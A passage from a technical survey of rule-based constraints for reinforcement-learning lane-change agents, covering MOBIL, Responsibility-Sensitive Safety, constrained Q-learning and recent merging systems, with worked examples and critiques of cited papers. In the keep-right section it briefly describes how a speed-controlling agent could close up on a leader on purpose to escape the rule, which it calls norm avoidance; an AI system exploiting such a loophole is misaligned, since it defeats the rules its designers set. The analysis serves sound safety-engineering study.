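MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking decelerations induced by lane changes", is a model of how drivers decide to change lanes. It takes the accelerations of the vehicles before and after a possible change from a separate model of how cars follow one another. Write a for acceleration before the change and ã for acceleration after it, with the subscripts "ego", "new" for the driver behind in the target lane and "old" for the driver behind in the present lane. The safety criterion is

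ã_new > −b_safe

with a typical b_safe of 4 m/s². The incentive criterion is

ã_ego − a_ego > p [ (a_new − ã_new) + (a_old − ã_old) ] + a_th

The left side is the ego vehicle's gain in acceleration, and the bracket is the combined loss to the two drivers behind. The politeness factor p, typically between 0 and 0.5, sets how much their loss counts. The threshold a_th, typically 0.2 m/s², prevents lane changes for trivial gains. For European traffic, the model adds a bias of 0.2 m/s² towards the right lane.

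Suppose the ego vehicle would gain 1 m/s² of acceleration by moving left, the driver behind in the left lane would go from a steady speed to braking at 3.75 m/s², and there is nobody behind in the right lane. A selfish driver, with p = 0, changes lanes because the gain of 1 exceeds the threshold of 0.2. With p = 0.5, the gain would have to exceed 0.5 × 3.75 + 0.2 = 2.075, so the driver stays. The decision changes at p ≈ 0.21.

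The politeness factor can also favour moving over. If the ego vehicle is holding up a driver in its present lane who could accelerate by 2.5 m/s² after the change, the combined loss falls to 1.25. The change now passes even with p = 0.5, because the gain only has to exceed 0.825. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* presents this as a novel feature, since it lets a "pushy" driver induce a slower one to move over. The courtesy limit of 2 m/s² cannot encourage a lane change in this way.

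Both criteria are either met or not, so a designer could turn them into a binary cost. But p trades the ego vehicle's gain against other people's losses, and a separate constraint is supposed to avoid that trade-off. With p = 0.5, the car may force another driver to brake at 3.75 m/s² whenever its own gain is above 2.075 m/s². A courtesy limit forbids this however much the ego vehicle would gain. A reinforcement learning agent already has a reward for its own progress, so it needs only the safety criterion and some limit on the burden on others.

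Such limits are hard to infer from observing traffic. *Lateral driving behaviour*, a set of TU Delft lecture slides, points out that an observer sees lane changes but not the reasoning behind them. A driver who cuts in may be impolite or may not have seen the other car.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a much stricter rule. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out to formalise the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, starts from five common-sense rules, including "Do not hit someone from behind" and "Do not cut-in recklessly".

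The distance between a rear car at speed v_r and a front car at speed v_f is safe if the two cannot collide in the following case. The front car suddenly brakes to a standstill at a rate of up to a_front. The rear car accelerates at up to a_acc during a reaction time ρ and then brakes to a standstill at a rate of at least a_rear. The smallest safe distance is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)² / (2 a_rear) − v_f² / (2 a_front)

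or zero if this is negative. Take the same two cars, with a reaction time of 1 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking rates of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. The rear car covers 46 m while its driver reacts and reaches 47 m/s. It needs another 47²/8 ≈ 276 m to stop, while the ego vehicle needs only 30²/16 ≈ 56 m. The safe distance is therefore about 266 m, more than nine times the 28 m that the safety limit requires.

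Both rules let the rear car brake at 4 m/s². The table starts from the safety limit and adds the other assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|
| The driver behind brakes at once; the ego vehicle holds its speed | 28 m |
| The driver behind takes 1 s to react | 43 m |
| The car behind also accelerates at 2 m/s² during that second | 52 m |
| The ego vehicle also brakes to a standstill at 8 m/s² | 266 m |

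Nearly all of the difference comes from the last line, which concerns the ego vehicle's own braking. The agent partly controls this braking. The ego vehicle will hardly ever brake to a standstill just after a lane change if the road ahead is empty, but it may have to if it moves in close behind a queue. A designer could therefore let the required gap depend on the traffic ahead, though the guarantee would then no longer cover an obstacle that appears without warning.

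The distance also depends heavily on the braking rates. In their simulation of city traffic, Naumann and colleagues assume that the rear car can brake at 7 m/s² and may accelerate at 3 m/s² while its driver reacts. These figures would reduce the motorway distance to 155 m. For two cars at 50 km/h, they give about 24 m between the ego vehicle and a human driver behind it. The distance to the car ahead is only 3.5 m because the ego vehicle reacts within 0.1 s. The ego vehicle therefore moves close to the car ahead before changing lanes, which leaves more room for the driver behind.

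### What other drivers may do

Every lane-change rule depends on an assumption about other drivers. Wang and colleagues assume that surrounding cars will keep their speed and lane, and their rule cancels a lane change if any predicted distance falls below a threshold. In the example, the faster car would reach the ego vehicle in two seconds, so the rule would cancel the change. This amounts to a courtesy limit of zero over the prediction horizon. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a similar rule, under which others must be able to continue uninterrupted, but call it over-cautious for most societies because the car would block traffic.

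Naumann and colleagues describe an even more cautious rule from earlier work, in which the driver behind has no duty to keep a safe distance until the lane change is complete. If the change takes four seconds, the designer has to allow for the car behind accelerating the whole time. With ρ = 4 and no cap on that car's speed, the formula gives a safe distance of about 491 m for the example.

A designer who assumes nothing about how other cars will behave can't permit any lane change. If the front car may stop instantly, the last term of the formula disappears and the required distance is about 322 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a driver would then have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. If the rear car might brake at only 1 m/s², the distance is about 1,094 m, and if it might never brake, no distance is enough. Staying in the lane is no safer, because the car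 behind in that lane might never brake either. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues include a diagram of a car that is surrounded by others and can't prevent them from hitting it, and they write that forbidding such situations "amounts to staying in the parking lot". If every such collision counts as possible, the deletion algorithm removes every state in which another car could reach the ego vehicle.

They therefore argue that regulators should fix the parameters, which determine what each driver may assume about the others. If everyone keeps to these assumptions and responds properly to danger, there are no collisions. If the front car brakes harder than a_front, the proof no longer applies and the rear car may hit it.

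Their rule for following another car limits the driver's response, not the gap itself. When the gap becomes too short, the rear driver may accelerate at no more than a_acc during the reaction time and must then brake at a_rear or harder until the gap is safe again. As a binary cost, this is

c(s,a) = 1[ the gap has been unsafe for longer than ρ and the braking is below a_rear ]

with a second term for accelerating too hard before then. Like the rule against failing to slow down in the section on budgets, it suits a zero budget. The agent does need an action for braking, and the state needs a clock that shows how long the gap has been unsafe.

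Drivers can also always follow the rule when several cars are nearby, because each car only sets an upper limit on acceleration, and obeying the strictest limit satisfies the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this would fail if drivers also had to speed up for a fast car behind them. A driver between a braking car and an approaching one would then have to brake and accelerate at once.

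Cutting in is harder, because the driver behind needs time to respond. Naumann and colleagues propose that a cut-in is not reckless if the ego vehicle indicates, starts with at least the safe distance to the car behind in the new lane, and crosses the lane marking slowly, and if the driver of that car then keeps a safe distance for a set response time, for which they use two seconds. If that driver closes the gap instead, the ego vehicle returns to its old lane. To make this possible, the driver behind in the old lane must keep a safe distance until the ego vehicle has fully left. To express this rule, the state must include the indicator and another clock.

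Naumann and colleagues tested the method in a simulated lane change on a street in Karlsruhe. The ego vehicle merged when the simulated driver behind was cooperative and gave up after a while when the driver was uncooperative. The researchers report no speeds or accelerations, because these would depend on how well the assumed cooperation matches real drivers. The simulation shows that the procedure works as intended, but it does not measure how often real drivers would make room.

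### Three rules for motorway driving

*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) defines binary rules for the three actions of the running example and uses them in the traffic simulator SUMO. Lane numbers start at 0 on the right and increase to the left.

The safety rule has two parts:

c_safe(s,a) = 1[ a is not safe ]

c_lane(s,a) = 1[ l_next < 0 ] + 1[ l_next ≥ number of lanes ]

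A planner supplies the first label by predicting how the traffic will develop and checking that the car keeps a desired time gap to the vehicles ahead. The second label is 1 if the next lane, l_next, would be off the road.

For keeping right, let Δt be the time until the car would reach the nearest vehicle ahead in a given lane if it drove at its desired speed. The threshold is 10 s:

c_right(s,a) = 1[ a ≠ right and Δt_right > 10 and Δt_same > 10 ]

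c_left(s,a) = 1[ a = left and Δt_left > 10 and Δt_same > 10 ]

The first formula requires the car to move right when its lane and the lane to the right are both clear for more than 10 s. The second forbids it from moving left when its lane and the lane to the left are clear.

The comfort rule allows at most two lane changes in 10 s. The agent makes a decision every 2 s, so this period covers five decisions. Before taking an action a, the agent estimates how many lane changes it will make over the current decision and the next four if it takes a and then follows its policy. It may take a only if the estimate is at most 2. Kalweit and colleagues also tried a version that permits optional lane changes only if the car's expected speed rises by more than 0.25 m/s within 10 s.

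Kalweit and colleagues note that Germany's traffic regulations contain a rule corresponding to their keep-right rule. Erdmann, presenting SUMO's own lane-change model, describes the obligation as driving on the right unless the car is overtaking or will do so in the near future. He adds that the model is biased towards German motorway traffic. The 10 s threshold that Kalweit and colleagues chose for their experiments puts a number on "near future".

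### Testing the keep-right rule

Both formulas depend only on vehicles ahead. Suppose the ego vehicle is in the left lane, the road ahead is clear in both lanes, and another car is beside it on the right. Keeping the lane breaks the keep-right rule, moving right would cause a collision, and moving left would take the car off the road, so all three actions have a label of 1. Kalweit and colleagues resolve such conflicts by giving safety priority, so the car stays in its lane.

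The rule also needs a special case for the rightmost lane. If the program treats the missing lane to its right as empty, the first formula requires the car to drive off the road. Setting Δt_right to 0 in the rightmost lane avoids this.

The rule stops applying when the ego vehicle follows another vehicle closely. Suppose the ego vehicle has a desired speed of 120 km/h and is in the left lane behind a car doing 100 km/h, with the right lane empty. At its desired speed it would close in by 5.6 m each second, so Δt_same is 10.8 s at a distance of 60 m and 9.9 s at 55 m. At 60 m it must move right, but at 55 m it may stay in the left lane indefinitely. At 100 km/h, 55 m is an ordinary two-second gap, so almost any car that catches up with this leader is exempt. Yet it is not overtaking anyone, and by Erdmann's description it should move right. An agent that also controlled its speed could close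 up on purpose, which would be norm avoidance.

The designer could close this loophole by deleting the condition on Δt_same from the first formula. The ego vehicle would then have to move right, where none of the three rules forbids it from passing the slower car on the wrong side. A ban on overtaking on the right would have to limit the ego vehicle's speed, which an agent with three lane actions doesn't control.

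The second formula also permits some pointless lane changes. If the ego vehicle's own lane is clear but there is a slow car in the left lane, Δt_left is below 10 s, so moving left has a cost of 0, even though this is more pointless than moving into an empty left lane, which the formula forbids. An agent rewarded for speed has little reason to make this move, so the mistake may never show in a test, but it could if the reward changed. Using only the condition on Δt_same would fix the formula.

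### Testing the limit on lane changes

The keep-right rule can require a lane change that the comfort rule forbids. Suppose the ego vehicle moves right at second 0 and left at second 4 to pass a lorry. At second 8 the lorry leaves the motorway and the right lane is clear, so the keep-right rule requires the ego vehicle to move right again. But the comfort rule, using the two clocks from the section on binary costs, forbids a third change until second 10, because the earlier of the two changes was only 8 s ago. Moving left would leave the road, so no action is permitted. Giving safety priority doesn't resolve this, because the conflict is between the other two rules.

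The version by Kalweit and colleagues gives a different result because it counts future lane changes instead of past ones. At second 8, the agent's estimate is one change in the next ten seconds, which is within the limit. It moves right, its third lane change in eight seconds. If the estimate at second 0 had accounted for the lorry leaving, it would have been 3, and the agent would have had to choose differently.

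The estimate is also an average. If traffic will lead to either one or three lane changes with equal probability, the estimate is 2 and the agent may proceed, although it will break the limit half the time. Because the estimate depends on the policy, the label for the same state and action can also change during training, whereas with the clocks the label depends only on the extended state. In simulation, Kalweit and colleagues' agent satisfied all the rules at every step, so either such conflicts were rare or it learned to avoid them.

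A designer who prefers the clocks can remove the conflict with an exception:

c_right(s,a) = 1[ a ≠ right and Δt_right > 10 and Δt_same > 10 and the other rules permit moving right ]

Every state then has a permitted action, provided that keeping the lane never breaks the safety rule. If the keep-right rule applies, the other rules permit moving right. If it doesn't apply, keeping the lane is permitted, because it isn't a lane change and is assumed to be safe. The deletion algorithm would therefore delete no states.

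### Why keeping the lane counts as safe

Kalweit and colleagues state this assumption as "Driving straight is always safe." It holds only because a separate controller in SUMO handles acceleration and keeps a safe distance to the vehicle ahead. If a lorry ahead brakes, the agent can choose "keep lane" and the controller slows the car down. Wang and colleagues divide control in the same way, and staying in the lane replaces every dangerous lane change. According to PTV Group's *How the Automatic Lane Change (ALC) Decision Model works*, the lane-change model for automated vehicles in its traffic software works only with adaptive cruise control switched on, because cruise control regulates distance and speed.

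If the agent also controlled the speed, "keep lane and hold speed" could end in a crash, as in the braking model, and the designer would have to calculate which states are feasible. Even with the separate controller, the assumption can fail, because the controller can prevent a collision only if it has enough room to brake. It may not have enough if another driver cuts in just ahead and brakes, or if something falls off a lorry.

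In such a case the wrong label also affects the other rules. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* explains that a car must swerve into the next lane to avoid a sudden obstacle, even if this breaks rules about lanes, as long as it causes no other crash. Suppose an obstacle appears in front of a car that has changed lanes twice in the last ten seconds. With the clocks, the comfort rule forbids another change. Giving safety priority doesn't help, because keeping the lane counts as safe by definition. The action mask leaves only "keep lane", and the car hits the obstacle. The designer can prevent this by making the safety label for keeping the lane depend on the distance ahead, and by suspending the comfort rule when that label is 1. But then some states may have no safe action.

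### Graded measures of the burden on others

Under the courtesy rule, forcing someone to brake at 2.1 m/s² counts as much as forcing them to brake at 3.9 m/s², and ten lane changes that each cause braking at 1.9 m/s² aren't counted at all. The simplest graded alternative is to sum b_req over a drive, which distinguishes these cases but brings back the problems of weights and units described in the section on binary costs.

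Yang, Li and colleagues use a broader measure, which they call harmony. Their cost combines safety, comfort and efficiency with equal weights. The safety part rises with the square of the speed difference and falls with the square of the distance, so a close, fast car adds much more than a distant one. They rescale the parts to similar ranges before adding them, so a lane change that is bad for safety can score as well as one that is merely slow.

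To evaluate lane changes, they measure how far the speeds of nearby vehicles deviate from their average, citing research that links uneven speeds to accidents. But this measure can improve when the ego vehicle cuts another driver off. With a lorry at 25 m/s, the ego vehicle at 30 m/s and the faster car at 45 m/s, the average deviation is 7.8 m/s. If the ego vehicle cuts in and forces the faster car to brake hard to 30 m/s, the average deviation falls to 2.2 m/s.

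Liu and colleagues include a binary rule as one part of a graded cost. In their model of three cars on a motorway, a car incurs a cost of 1 for each vehicle whose right of way it disregards. The rear car is responsible for avoiding a rear-end collision, and a car that changes lanes is responsible for avoiding accidents during the change. Each lane change also adds a cost of 1, and each half-second step in which two cars are dangerously close adds 4. Disregarding one vehicle's right of way therefore carries the same cost as one lane change, so a car can offset it by making one fewer lane change.

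Social conditions can also be added separately to a controller that is already safe. *Risk-based Socially-Compliant Behavior Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Lyu, Luo and Dolan, 2024) does this to exclude behaviour that is safe but goes against human intuition, while interfering with the controller as little as possible. Its risk measure distinguishes between classes of vehicle. A rule for the gap behind could do the same, with a lower braking limit for a loaded lorry than for a car, if the state records the type of vehicle behind.

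## Training an agent to change lanes under binary rules

An action mask stops the ego vehicle from breaking a rule, but an agent trained without the mask may still plan to take the forbidden action later. In the Pac-Man experiments, an agent masked only after training won fewer games than an agent without norms. Kalweit and colleagues avoid this problem by also applying the mask during learning, when the agent calculates the value of its actions.

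### Masking at execution and masking in the update

Kalweit and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small decision problem. The agent first chooses between two branches. The lower branch is safe and gives a reward of 2. The upper branch splits into a safe path with a reward of 1 and a path with a reward of 3 that passes through an unsafe state.

| Method | Learned value of the upper branch | Learned value of the lower branch | Return |
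|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 3 | 2 | 3, through the unsafe state |
| Mask at execution only | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mask in the update and at execution | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the mask applies only during execution, the agent takes the upper branch because it expects to earn 3. At the second fork, the mask removes the unsafe path, and the agent can no longer reach the lower branch.

Suppose the ego vehicle is behind a lorry on a motorway, shortly before its exit. It could overtake and still make the exit, but only by cutting in too closely in front of the lorry. An agent that is masked only at execution moves left to overtake, but the mask then blocks it from cutting in, and it misses the exit. An agent trained with the mask stays behind the lorry.

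The constrained update differs from ordinary Q-learning only in the range of the maximum, which now covers the permitted actions A(s′) instead of all actions:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_{a′ ∈ A(s′)} Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

In the first section, the estimate for moving left rose from 8 to 8.175 because the best action in the next state was worth 10. If that action is forbidden and the best permitted one is worth 7.5, the update target is 0.75 + 0.9 × 7.5 = 7.5, and the estimate falls from 8 to 7.95.

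The update needs a label for every action in the next state, including actions the agent has never tried there. Rules written as formulas provide these labels. The designer can therefore change a rule and retrain the agent on the same data. The data can contain violations, because no other estimate uses the value of a forbidden action.

Blocking forbidden actions only while the agent collects data can distort what it learns. Suppose the reward is −1 for each second until the car arrives, and all value estimates start at 0. If the agent never tries a forbidden action, the estimate for that action stays at 0 while the estimates for permitted actions fall. An ordinary update then uses this 0 as the best value available and draws the agent towards states with forbidden actions.

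If no action is permitted in the next state, the maximum is undefined. One solution is to set it to −∞, which then spreads back to earlier states, as in barrier learning. Kalweit and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that keeping the lane is always safe.

### Rules that span several decisions

To apply the comfort rule, which allows at most two lane changes in five decisions, the agent learns five estimates for each state-action pair, J₁ to J₅, where Jₕ is the expected number of lane changes over h decisions. Let j be 1 if the present action is a lane change and 0 otherwise. The updates are

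J₁(s,a) ← J₁(s,a) + α [ j − J₁(s,a) ]

Jₕ(s,a) ← Jₕ(s,a) + α [ j + Jₕ₋₁(s′,a*) − Jₕ(s,a) ] for h = 2, …, 5

where a* is the permitted action with the highest Q-value in s′. Each estimate builds on the next shorter one. If the car changes lanes now and J₄ for its next action is 1.5, the new figure for J₅ is 2.5, which is over the limit.

The sum needs no discount factor because it has a fixed length. A discounted sum could not express this rule. With a discount factor of 0.8, changing lanes at the first two decisions gives a discounted sum of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and the rule allows it. Changing lanes at the third, fourth and fifth decisions gives a smaller sum, 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 = 1.56, but the rule forbids it. Any limit that permits the first plan would therefore also permit the second.

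### A gap in the convergence proof

Kalweit and colleagues present a proof that a related method, constrained policy iteration, converges to the best deterministic policy that follows the rules. In each round k, the computer evaluates the current policy πₖ. For each state, it lists the actions Aₖ(s) after which πₖ would commit no violation within a fixed number of steps, H. The new policy takes the best action on each list. The proof claims that the value never falls from one round to the next:

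Vₖ(s) ≤ max_{a ∈ Aₖ(s)} Qₖ(s,a) ≤ Vₖ₊₁(s)

This holds for rules with fixed labels if every state has a permitted action and the initial policy follows the rules everywhere. Every permitted action then passes the check in every round, so the method is ordinary policy iteration with fewer actions to choose from.

The argument fails for rules that span several decisions. The lists are based on the assumption that the agent will follow the old policy after the present action, but the new policy may also change its later actions. Suppose a rule allows a car in the right lane of a three-lane motorway to change lanes at most once in two decisions. Moving to the middle lane earns a reward of 5, and moving from there to the left lane earns another 1. Staying in its lane earns nothing, and doing so at the first decision ends the drive.

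| Round | First decision | Decision in the middle lane | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | keep | keep | 0 |
| 1 | move | move | 6 |
| 2 | keep | move | 0 |
| 3 | keep | move | 0 |

In round 0, each lane change looks acceptable because the old policy makes no other lane change. The new policy makes both and breaks the rule. In the next round, changing lanes at the first decision counts as two lane changes, so the car keeps its lane, and later rounds give the same result. The value falls from 6 to 0, and the method never finds the best permitted plan, which is to change lanes once and earn 5. The inequality fails because the policy's first action is no longer on its list of acceptable actions.

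Changing only one decision per round would not help. In the middle lane, the count covers only future lane changes, so a second move is still counted as if it were the first. The clocks from the section on binary costs solve this by recording recent lane changes in the state. The second move then has a fixed label of 1, and policy iteration finds the plan worth 5.

The list can also be empty. In the braking model with H = 2, holding speed at distance 7 and speed 4 passes the check, although it makes a crash certain. One step later, no action passes, so the new policy has none to choose from.

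Kalweit and colleagues leave further theory to future work. Their driving agent uses a neural network and estimated lane-change counts, which the proof does not cover, so the evidence that the agent follows the rules comes from experiments.

### Experiments in 2020

The first experiment used larger versions of the forked decision problem. These added between one and ten branches that offered higher returns but led through unsafe states. Kalweit and colleagues compared constrained Q-learning with ordinary Q-learning that received a reward of −∞ for entering an unsafe state. The constrained agent found the best policy with 25% fewer samples when there was one extra branch, and with up to 90% fewer when there were ten.

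These savings come mostly from knowing the rules beforehand. The constrained agent had a list of forbidden actions from the start, while the other agent had to enter each unsafe state to learn that it was unsafe. The second agent therefore has more to discover when there are more unsafe branches.

The main experiment used the SUMO traffic simulator and the three rules from the previous section, on safety, keeping right and comfort. The reward depended only on how close the car's speed was to its desired speed:

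r = 1 − |v − v_desired| / v_desired

Each agent trained for 2.5 million update steps on the same 500,000 transitions, collected by a randomly exploring policy. Kalweit and colleagues repeated the training ten times and tested the agents in traffic of 20 to 80 vehicles.

They compared constrained Q-learning with three alternatives. The first applied a mask only at execution. The second subtracted penalties from the reward, and the third added penalties to the error that the network minimises during training. For each penalty method, they tried 50 random weight settings and kept the one with the fewest violations among those whose agent still changed lanes. Both penalty methods also used the safety mask at execution, so their agents could break only the other two rules.

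Only the constrained agent followed every rule at every step, and it also drove close to its desired speed. No setting of the penalty methods gave both high speed and few violations. The agent that used a mask only during execution never changed lanes in any of the ten runs.

Kalweit and colleagues do not explain this last result. One possible cause is the comfort rule, which counts the lane changes that the agent's policy would make. A policy trained without rules may change lanes so often that the count always exceeds the limit, in which case the mask removes every lane change.

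The comparison with reward penalties is less convincing because the penalties did not match the rules. The penalty for keeping right was the car's lane number at each step, counted from 0 on the right, so a car legally overtaking a long queue was penalized the whole time. The penalty for comfort applied to every lane change, not just to those above the limit of two. A penalty based on the binary labels might have worked better.

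Kalweit and colleagues present the third alternative as a Lagrangian method, but it has no multiplier that rises and falls with the number of violations. For a forbidden action, it adds λQ² to the squared error (y − Q)², where y is the figure that the network should learn. The sum is smallest at

Q = y / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a forbidden action worth 10 gets an estimate of 5. The term makes a forbidden action less attractive only if the action's value is positive. If the reward were −1 per second, values would be negative, and the same term would raise them towards zero, making forbidden actions more attractive.

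### Training on recorded traffic

Kalweit and colleagues also trained an agent on highD, a public dataset with 147 hours of German motorway recordings filmed from above. They extracted the five seconds before and after each lane change and divided them into two-second steps. This gave about 20,000 transitions with 5,000 lane changes. They then tested the agent in SUMO.

With 20 to 40 vehicles, the agent trained on recordings performed as well as the one trained in simulation, but the difference between them was larger with 50 or more. The agent trained on recordings also did better than the agent trained in simulation with a mask only at execution, although that agent never changed lanes and was easy to beat.

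A quarter of the transitions are lane changes, far more than in normal driving. Each ten-second sequence contains exactly one, so the agent had no examples of a driver changing lanes twice in quick succession. It had to infer the lane-change count for the comfort rule by combining sequences.

Nobody tested either agent in a real car, so the result on recordings shows only that the method can learn from real traffic. The agents also never had to control their speed, and nobody tested a multiplier method or penalties that matched the rules.

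### Carrying a driving style over to new rules

A designer may want a car to drive like a particular driver but follow rules that this driver ignored. Kalweit, Werling and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, estimate the driver's reward from recorded behaviour and then use it in the constrained update. They assume that the driver chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)). The difference in value between two actions a and b then follows from how often the driver chooses each:

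Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)

If the driver moves left four times as often as they keep their lane, the Q-value of moving left is log 4 ≈ 1.39 higher than that of keeping the lane. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from each Q-value gives the immediate reward.

Let V be the value of a state without the new rules and V_C its value with them. For a permitted action, the constrained update leads to

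Q_C(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[ V(s′) − V_C(s′) ]

The agent thus keeps the driver's preferences but subtracts the future costs assigned under the rules. In the example, if these costs are 2 points higher after moving left than after keeping the lane, the agent keeps its lane.

The "driver" in the test was an agent trained without constraints in the traffic simulator SUMO. The new agent had to imitate it on a three-lane road where cars must move right if there is a gap of at least 20 seconds. It trained on 50,000 samples. In five training runs, each tested in traffic of 30 to 90 vehicles, it committed no violations and was only slightly slower than the original agent. It also did well with 1,000 samples, or about half an hour of driving.

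The imitating agent did much better than an agent that used constrained Q-learning with the true reward. But both trained for only 100,000 steps, compared with 2.5 million in the earlier lane-change study, so the result shows faster learning but not necessarily a better final policy. The demonstrations also suited the method well because they came from an agent that had learned to maximise a reward, and human drivers may be less consistent.

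### Merging with a budget and a filter

Some newer systems combine a filter with a budget for costs. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, train a simulated car to join a motorway from a slip road. The car chooses twice a second whether to move left or right, accelerate, slow down or hold its course. Its cost is the sum of terms for collisions, predicted problems and pointless actions, such as moving right after it has merged. One predicted problem is an occupied target lane, which is labelled 1 if another vehicle is within 5 m of the car lengthwise and their speeds differ by at most 1.5 m/s, and 0 otherwise.

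A multiplier keeps the discounted total cost within a budget, which ranges from 0 to 0.1 depending on how much risk the user accepts and how dense the traffic is. For example, a risk preference of 45% and a traffic density of 0.57 give a budget of 0.0595.

Before the car acts, a planner simulates the chosen action and looks five steps ahead. If it predicts a collision, the car slows down instead. The planner treats slowing down as safe without checking, which could be wrong if a lorry is close behind. Kalweit and colleagues make a similar assumption about keeping the lane.

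Li and colleagues trained the agent in medium traffic and tested it on 400 drives at each of three densities. The table shows the results in dense traffic. A drive is successful if the car reaches its goal with a total cost below 0.5.

| Agent | Successful drives | Average cost | Collisions in 400 drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 94.5% | 0.44 | 4 |
| Multiplier | 97.2% | 0.23 | 1 |
| Multiplier and filter | 98.3% | 0.02 | 4 |
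| Full method | 99.0% | 0.02 | 1 |

The full method also uses several future steps in each value update. The filter reduced the average cost by about 90%, but there were too few collisions to tell whether it prevented any. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm without constraints, did about as well in dense traffic, with 99.5% of drives successful and an average cost of 0.01. But it took slightly longer to merge and had seven collisions in medium traffic, compared with two for the full method.

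Li and colleagues also tested four budgets between 0.001 and 0.1. The reward hardly changed, and a budget of 0.01 gave the best cost and reward. This weakens the case for adjusting the budget to the user, since even a user who accepts more risk would gain nothing from a budget above 0.01.

The filter applies only when the agent executes an action, so the value of the next state still averages over all the actions the policy might choose, including those the filter would reject. When the filter replaces an action, the agent stores the replacement with its reward and cost, so it never observes the cost of the rejected action. Li and colleagues offer a proof that replacing unsafe actions lowers the total cost, but they assume that the replacement leads to lower costs at every later step.

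### A table of safe distances

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) relies more heavily on binary rules. The system calculates a safe distance to each of four vehicles: those ahead and behind in its current lane and in the adjacent lane. A binary label for each vehicle shows whether the ego vehicle keeps that distance. For each of the 16 possible combinations of labels, a table lists which actions are permitted from among speeding up, holding speed, slowing down and changing lanes.

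If all four distances are safe, the table permits every action. If only the vehicle ahead is too close, the car may slow down or change lanes. If all four are too close, it may only hold its speed, which is again a default and is not known to be safe.

The system has 11 neural networks: one for all four actions, four for sets of three and six for sets of two. The network for all four actions selects an action first. If the table rejects it, a network without that action selects another, and so on. The labels also affect the reward, which is the car's speed divided by its desired speed when the required distances are safe and 0 otherwise.

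Yan and colleagues compared this system with several others in the driving simulator CARLA. In some tests, other cars sometimes forced their way into the ego vehicle's lane. The table shows the share of drives without a collision, except in the last column, which shows how often the ego vehicle took its exit in normal traffic.

| System | Two lanes, normal traffic | Two lanes, forced lane changes | Took the exit |
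|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning with a neural network | 8.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Multiplier | 96.9% | 37.9% | 0.0% |
| Best action that passes a safety check | 100% | 38.0% | 42.3% |
| Yan and colleagues' system | 100% | 92.9% | 80.2% |

In normal two-lane traffic, a simple safety check at execution was enough to prevent collisions. The gap between the systems was much larger in the exit task, where the car has to reach the right lane in time. In this kind of task, an agent should know in advance which actions it will be able to take. But the systems differ in several ways, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them.

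The new system is not fully safe either. On a road with more than two lanes, it had no collisions in normal traffic but crashed in 13.4% of drives when other drivers forced their way in. Having a safe distance when the system decides offers limited protection if another driver then closes the gap.

The tests also took place at low speeds, with the ego vehicle driving at up to 10 m/s (36 km/h). It had exact data on all vehicles within 50 m. The simulated car needs about 8 m to stop at that speed but about 75 m at 30 m/s, so on a real motorway it would have to detect vehicles further ahead.

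During training, each network takes the maximum over its own set of actions, whether or not the table permits them. The estimates of the network for all four actions can therefore depend on an action that the table will reject, as in Kalweit and colleagues' example. This network also learns only from steps where the table accepted its proposal, so its estimates for rejected actions come from other situations where the same actions were safe. Yan and colleagues mention constrained Q-learning as earlier work but do not include it in their comparison.

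### Costs that change with the scene

Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, object to all fixed cost functions. In their example, a car drives straight beside a neighbouring vehicle, which also drives straight in one scene and is about to turn in the other. A fixed rule may assign the same cost to both scenes, although only the second requires the car to react.

Rong and colleagues' system simulates how the scene may develop and derives a graded danger signal from the result. When the signal is weak, a long-term policy weighs reward against a cost that depends on the predicted effects of each action. When the signal is strong, a short-term policy takes over and restricts the car to a safe region, whose boundary shifts with nearby vehicles. They report more successful drives than with existing methods and faster recovery from collisions, with an emphasis on successive intersections.

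However, a fixed binary function can label the two scenes differently if the state includes the neighbour's indicator or heading. Rong and colleagues include each neighbour's heading in the state, along with its distance, direction and speed. Predicting what will happen next may still improve the label, but a designer can turn the prediction into a yes-or-no rule, as Li and colleagues do in their filter. A learned danger signal is also harder to check than a rule with a stated distance.

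### Whether binary rules are still preferred

These three systems are too few to establish what most developers do, but they use binary rules mainly for a final check before the car acts. Their training signals are more varied:

| System | Signal during training | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Kalweit and colleagues | Reward for speed, with forbidden actions left out of the update | Binary labels for three rules |
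| Li and colleagues | Reward and a sum of costs with a budget | Predicted collision, yes or no |
| Yan and colleagues | Reward for speed, set to 0 when a required distance is unsafe | Table of binary distance labels |
| Rong and colleagues | Reward and a graded cost based on predictions | Safe region with a moving boundary |

A binary rule still seems the best choice for a lane change that the designer can judge before the car moves, provided the mask also applies in the update. Neither Li and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues compared their systems with an agent trained this way, so their results are no reason to abandon the rule. A graded cost is more useful when the danger depends on what other drivers do next, because a car that can't rule out a collision can still make one less likely.

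## Learning the binary cost from demonstrations and human labels

The previous sections covered rules that designers could write down, but drivers also follow many norms that aren't written anywhere. They leave more room behind a lorry than behind a car, for example, and few of them could say how much. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging on a motorway, where drivers can keep a shorter distance in slow, dense traffic but must keep a longer one at high speed or in bad weather. An agent can learn such norms from recordings of people who follow them, or from people's judgements of particular actions.

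### Inferring rules from behaviour

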